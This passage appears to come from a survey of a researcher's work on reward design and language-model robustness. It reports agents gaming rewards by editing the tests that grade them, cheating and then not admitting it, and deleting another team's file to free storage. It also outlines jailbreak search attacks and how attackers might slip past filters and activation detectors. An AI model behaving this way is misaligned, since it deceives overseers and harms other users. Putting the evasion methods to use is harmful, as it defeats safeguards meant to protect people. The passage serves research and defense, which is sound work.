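$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(f_k(\pi)-d_k\big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $f_k$ is how often it breaks rule $k$, $d_k$ is the limit on $f_k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty. If the limit for lava is 1% and the agent spends 5% of its time there, the penalty rises. Once that share drops below 1%, the penalty falls and the goal gets more weight in training.

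With five rules at once, the agent obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and his co-authors therefore also required it to succeed in 99% of episodes, which let it break some rules early in training while it learned the task. The agent then learned to reach the goal while obeying all five rules. The method also worked with four rules on a larger and more realistic map, though training took up to 50 million steps.

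This removes the need to guess weights, which caused trouble in the heating benchmark, but the designer still has to define each event correctly. An agent could satisfy a requirement to reach the oracle in 99% of games by reaching a hallucinated oracle, just as it could with the original check.

### MaestroMotif

A single learned reward also works poorly for instructions with several stages. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into skills, which are options in the option-critic sense. Bacon is seventh of ten authors on the paper, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

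A designer describes each skill in words, such as exploring a level, finding a staircase down or trading with a shopkeeper, and Motif's method supplies a separate reward for training each one. A language model then writes code that determines when a skill may start, when it ends and which skill comes next. Once the skills are trained, the model can turn a new instruction into a program that combines them without further training. Because code determines when a skill ends, the system doesn't use the learned termination rule that made option-critic's options shrink.

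MaestroMotif reached the oracle's level in 29% of games, compared with 2% for a Motif agent trained specifically for that instruction. This 2% is not comparable with Motif's 30% on the oracle task, because most of those successes never involved going near that level. On three multi-stage instructions, such as gaining experience, selling an item and then surviving for another 300 steps, MaestroMotif succeeded in 7% to 25% of games, while Motif and the other methods that took instructions in words never succeeded.

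The agent learned most skills poorly when it trained each one in separate episodes instead of training them together, because a skill such as trading is useful only after the agent has learned to explore and find a shop. The main limitation is that the agent can do only what it can achieve by combining its skills, so the designer has to anticipate which skills future tasks will need.

### Avoiding rare disasters

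Even a correct reward can allow rare disasters, and this concern motivates conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) develops the version with a reward at every step. Bacon is the fourth of its five authors.

The method starts from a standard formula for the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns $R$:

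$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

$\eta$ is a target return, and the agent loses points only when its return falls short of it. An older method counted the shortfall at the end of a run, which made it hard to tell which action was responsible. Muni and her co-authors track how many more penalty points the agent can take before it misses the target, and subtract any excess at the step where it occurs. If a target of −20 leaves room for 4 more penalty points and the agent drives into a crater with a 10-point penalty, it loses 6 points at that step (ignoring discounting).

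They tested this on a grid where the agent loses 1 point for each move and 10 for each crater. As they made $\alpha$ smaller, the agent switched to a longer route with fewer craters. The experiments used only small problems in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every situation, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks. The method also depends on the reward penalizing the disaster. A hallucinated oracle earns the full reward, so risk aversion would not discourage that exploit.

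### Rewards that run the code

Motif's check failed because it tested for a symbol instead of the agent's real location. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid a similar weakness in rewards for secure code by running the program. Bacon is the fourth of its six authors.

In their method, FALCON, a language model writes scripts that attack the program. A separate verifier looks for crashes and 21 kinds of suspicious behavior when the scripts run. A script can be misleading if, for example, it opens a secret file itself and then reports a leak. FALCON therefore rejects scripts that do not show the program itself causing the problem. In one set of tests, it rejected about 11% of the scripts.

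In the first experiment, a model tried to repair its code over five rounds, using different kinds of feedback. When a language model was the judge, the share of programs it considered secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed independent tests did not change. With FALCON, the corresponding gains were 33 and 25 points.

Le and colleagues then used each kind of feedback as a reward for training two small coding models. REAL is a reward based on a program that scans code for known problems, and SecCodePRM is a neural network trained to score security. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed independent tests of both function and security:

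| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

In the smaller model, the REAL and SecCodePRM rewards kept rising during training while performance on the independent tests fell. Combining those two rewards did not help, but adding FALCON to either one did. Combining rewards helped here when one of them depended on what the program did, so it is not harmful in itself.

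FALCON's training also has a gap, because a program gets full marks for security unless the verifier finds a violation, even if no attack script produced usable evidence. Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid punishing secure code. They acknowledge that reusing the same attacks may teach a model to defend against those attacks in particular.

### Recent evidence from language models

Motif's agent needed long training to find its exploit, but recent language models can find one without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them in small grid games where the visible reward leaves out a hidden safety goal. Leading models earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden goal, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

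Training can also replace honest problem-solving with cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could edit both their solutions and the tests that graded them. Some could solve the math problems properly but stopped doing so during reinforcement learning because exploiting the tests was easier. The experiment covers only this kind of loophole.

In tests, cheating is widespread among leading models, but some cheat far more often than others. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All of them cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic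 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Average rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models, so greater skill does not always bring more cheating, even though it makes more exploits possible.

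## How language-model robustness changes with scale

Motif's agent found, by trial and error, a situation that the success check wrongly counted as meeting the oracle. People who attack language models search in a similar way for text that makes a model misbehave. Such text might get a chatbot to answer a dangerous request (a *jailbreak*) or a spam filter to let a scam through. A model is *robust* to the extent that it keeps behaving correctly under attack. Bacon's study with FAR.AI measures how robustness changes as models get larger and as attackers and defenders use more compute.

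### From workshop to conference paper

In July 2024 Howe, Zając and colleagues presented *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* at a workshop on AI safety. The full paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later. Nikolaus Howe, who had worked with Bacon on Myriad, started the project in June 2023, ran many of the experiments and led the writing. According to the paper's list of contributions, Bacon "provided guidance throughout the duration of the project".

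The workshop version covered one family of models, four tasks and two attacks, and its largest adversarially trained model had 909 million parameters. The group trained models to withstand random text and then tested them against a much stronger attack. After four rounds of training, the attack succeeded less than 25% of the time on models above 100 million parameters, while on smaller models it still succeeded about 70% of the time after ten rounds. In the 2025 experiments, however, smaller models gained more from this kind of training than larger ones did. The 2025 paper covers larger models and more tasks, so it is the better guide where the two disagree.

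### The experiments

The main models are from the Pythia family and have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their developers trained them all in the same way on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so differences between them come mostly from size and chance. The group also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Six of the seven tasks are classification with two possible answers:

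- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review from IMDB is positive;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer;
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful;
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless.

The seventh task tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Robustness is easy to measure on classification tasks. A spam email with a few stray words added is still spam, so a model that stops labeling it as spam has made a mistake, whereas judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes more interpretation. Even very small models can classify text, so the group could compare models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. Companies also use classifiers as content filters, so their robustness has practical importance.

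The *attack success rate* is the share of a model's correct classifications that an attack makes wrong. If a model classifies 450 of 500 emails correctly and an attack flips 90 of those 450 answers, the rate is 20%.

All three attacks add text to the end of the input. The simplest tries random text until something works. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's gradients to guide its search, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. BEAST is a faster search that uses a language model to propose text, and the group ran it at a weaker setting than its inventors did.

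### Size alone is unreliable

Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes much harder to attack and sometimes easier. On the film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% for small Pythia models to under 20% for large ones. On spam, it rose between model sizes of 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

Chance explains some of this. For the workshop version, the group started from slightly different points near the end of a model's original training and varied the random numbers used to set up the classifier. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size. Two models can do equally well on ordinary emails but differ widely under attack, because ordinary training doesn't select for robustness.

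Spending more on an attack had a steadier effect. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. With $a = 0.5$, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten. An attack that works 1% of the time would then work about 9% of the time, and another hundredfold increase would bring it to about 50%. A model that withstands the best attack at today's budget may therefore fail against the same attack at a larger one.

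Larger models always take more compute to attack in absolute terms, because the attacker has to run the model at every step of the search. To separate this from real robustness, Howe and colleagues divide the attacker's compute by the compute used to train the model originally. By this measure, larger models were still harder to attack in most cases, and extra compute usually helped the attacker less against them. But on the password and word-length tasks, extra GCG compute helped almost equally at all model sizes, and on spam, extra BEAST compute helped more against larger models.

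### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model, correcting its mistakes and repeating. Each round of the group's procedure has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add the results, with their correct labels, to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from this pool and from 20,000 clean examples, with at most 80% from the pool.
3. Train the model on them, then make the attack stronger for the next round.

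Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved. The training also took little compute. On the spam task, an attack using one millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training using 0.001% of the original compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

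Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. A model ten times larger takes about ten times as much compute to train on each example, so even if it needs half as many rounds, it uses five times as much compute in total. Larger models are therefore a better choice when attacked examples are scarce, for instance when people write them by hand, and smaller models are better when compute is scarce.

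Comparing models after the same number of rounds is imperfect, however, because the attack strengthened at different rates. It grew from 8 search steps to 64 over 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model and over 60 rounds for the smallest. In the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps. Harder examples may explain some of the larger model's faster progress, but probably not all of it. The same pattern appeared in the workshop version, which used an attack of constant strength, though only up to 909 million parameters.

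Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so the group also tested whether protection carries over to attacks absent from training. Models of every size that trained against GCG gained protection against BEAST and a longer GCG search. When the attacker inserted text 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, no model was reliably protected, although the group ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

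*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI post that Bacon did not co-write, gives a possible reason. It suggests that larger models may learn a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. Such a rule would work less well as the suspicious text moved away from the end and would be useless when it was at the start, which is roughly what the later experiments found.

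The same post connects robustness to reward hacking. Training one model to score well with another is in effect a search for the second model's mistakes. Bacon's co-authors argue that a more robust reward model would be harder to exploit this way.

### Who gains as both sides spend more?

The 2025 paper is mainly about future models. In its impact statement, Bacon and seven co-authors warn of catastrophe if a powerful jailbroken model were "in the wrong hands—or out of human control altogether". They argue that robustness tests should therefore extend beyond today's levels of compute.

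To compare the two sides, the group estimated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results for each model fall roughly on a line, which corresponds to

$$A = kD^{s}.$$

$D$ is the defender's training compute, $A$ is the compute needed to attack one input, $s$ is the slope of the line, and $k$ depends on the model. In every model studied, $s$ was less than 1, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. If $s$ were 0.5, a hundred times the defense compute would require only ten times the attack compute. The slope was even less favorable to defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training.

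Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because the line is higher for larger models. The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers and a slope of 0.5. Each model is four times the size of the one above it.

| Model | Training compute | Attack compute | Attack compute with four times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
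| 2 | 400 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 640 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 5,120 | 10,240 |
| 5 | 25,600 | 40,960 | 81,920 |

Within each row, quadrupling the training compute only doubles the compute needed for an attack. But from one row to the next, training compute grows fourfold and attack compute eightfold, and by the fifth model a single attack takes more compute than all the adversarial training.

The attacker falls behind as models grow only if larger models take more search steps to fool. A model four times larger also takes four times as much compute to run, but that raises both sides' compute by the same factor. In the table, the number of steps doubles with each increase in size. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models did take more steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Adversarial training did not widen the gap. Larger Pythia models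 kept their initial advantage, and Qwen2.5 models differed less by size. The evidence that attackers fall behind as models grow is therefore good only for Pythia.

The extrapolation has other weaknesses. It depends most on the largest models, but the 11.6-billion-parameter model had only five rounds of adversarial training, so its line is based on few measurements. The group adversarially trained only classifiers. It attacked chat models on the refusal task but did not train them to resist. It also studied only one defense closely, and suggests that a more efficient way of finding attacked examples could shift the balance toward defenders.

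The defender spends compute on training once, while the attacker's figure is for a single input. Someone who wants to get a million spam emails past a filter might have to run the attack a million times, which makes the defender's position better than the slope suggests, but someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions may need to succeed only once. If the same text works on many inputs, the attacker needs less compute per input. The experiments searched for new text for each input, so they do not measure this saving.

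### Newer defenses

Defenders can also use more compute while a model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which Howe and colleagues cite, Wojciech Zaremba and co-authors at OpenAI found that reasoning models often resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The defender then needs extra compute for every answer, including answers to the great majority of users, who are not attacking the model.

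Training-based defenses still have trouble with unfamiliar attacks. *TRACER* (2026) trains models to resist *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The method still worked when the attacks were reworded, but the paper claims robustness only to known or closely related attacks and recommends adding safeguards that operate while the model is running.

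Leading developers now combine several defenses. If an attack had to pass three independent filters that each missed 10% of attacks, only 0.1% would get through. But the filters are not independent in practice, because a disguise that gets past one may get past the others. Simple filters can also be weak. Howe and colleagues tried flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the BEAST attack raised the average improbability of only 9 of 21 inputs.

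*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system. The first stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the lowest attack success rate of any approach the company had tested. At that point nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. The company's earlier system had been vulnerable to attacks that split harmful information into harmless-looking pieces.

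The first stage has to use little compute because attacks are rare. If 100 of every million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch 95 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged prompt would annoy many users, but sending those prompts to a second check means that the more compute-intensive classifier runs on only about 1% of the traffic.

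One option is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of research papers, probes can detect jailbreaks well enough for real products while using a tiny fraction of the compute a language-model classifier needs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first stage.

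Mila's profile of Bacon lists a paper on a related method, *Generative Meta-Models are Adversarial Classifiers*. It builds on *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, in which Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on a language model's activations. The separate model learns what typical activations look like, much as an image generator learns what photographs look like. The detection method uses it to reconstruct the activations that a new prompt produces. The reconstruction error should be small for an ordinary prompt and larger if an attack has pushed the activations into an unusual region, in which case the system can flag the prompt.

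The detector needs no labeled attacks, so defenders need not have seen a similar attack before. The paper reports that reconstruction error separates attacks from harmless prompts about as well as competing methods. Engineers can also make a language model safer by editing its activations, but large edits may make it refuse harmless requests or produce nonsense. The paper tests using the activation model to pull edited activations back toward typical ones, which lowered attack success while limiting both side effects.

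The method assumes that attacks produce unusual activations. This is plausible for the odd strings of text that searches like GCG find, but a jailbreak in fluent prose may look more ordinary. Another detector, *TrajGuard* (2026), follows activations as the model writes its reply. It caught 95% of attacks in its tests, including some fluent ones that hid a harmful request inside a story. An attacker who knows about the detector and can see the model's activations is a harder problem, because they could search for text that jailbreaks the model while keeping its activations looking normal. *TrajGuard* lists this as an unsolved problem for all defenses of this type.
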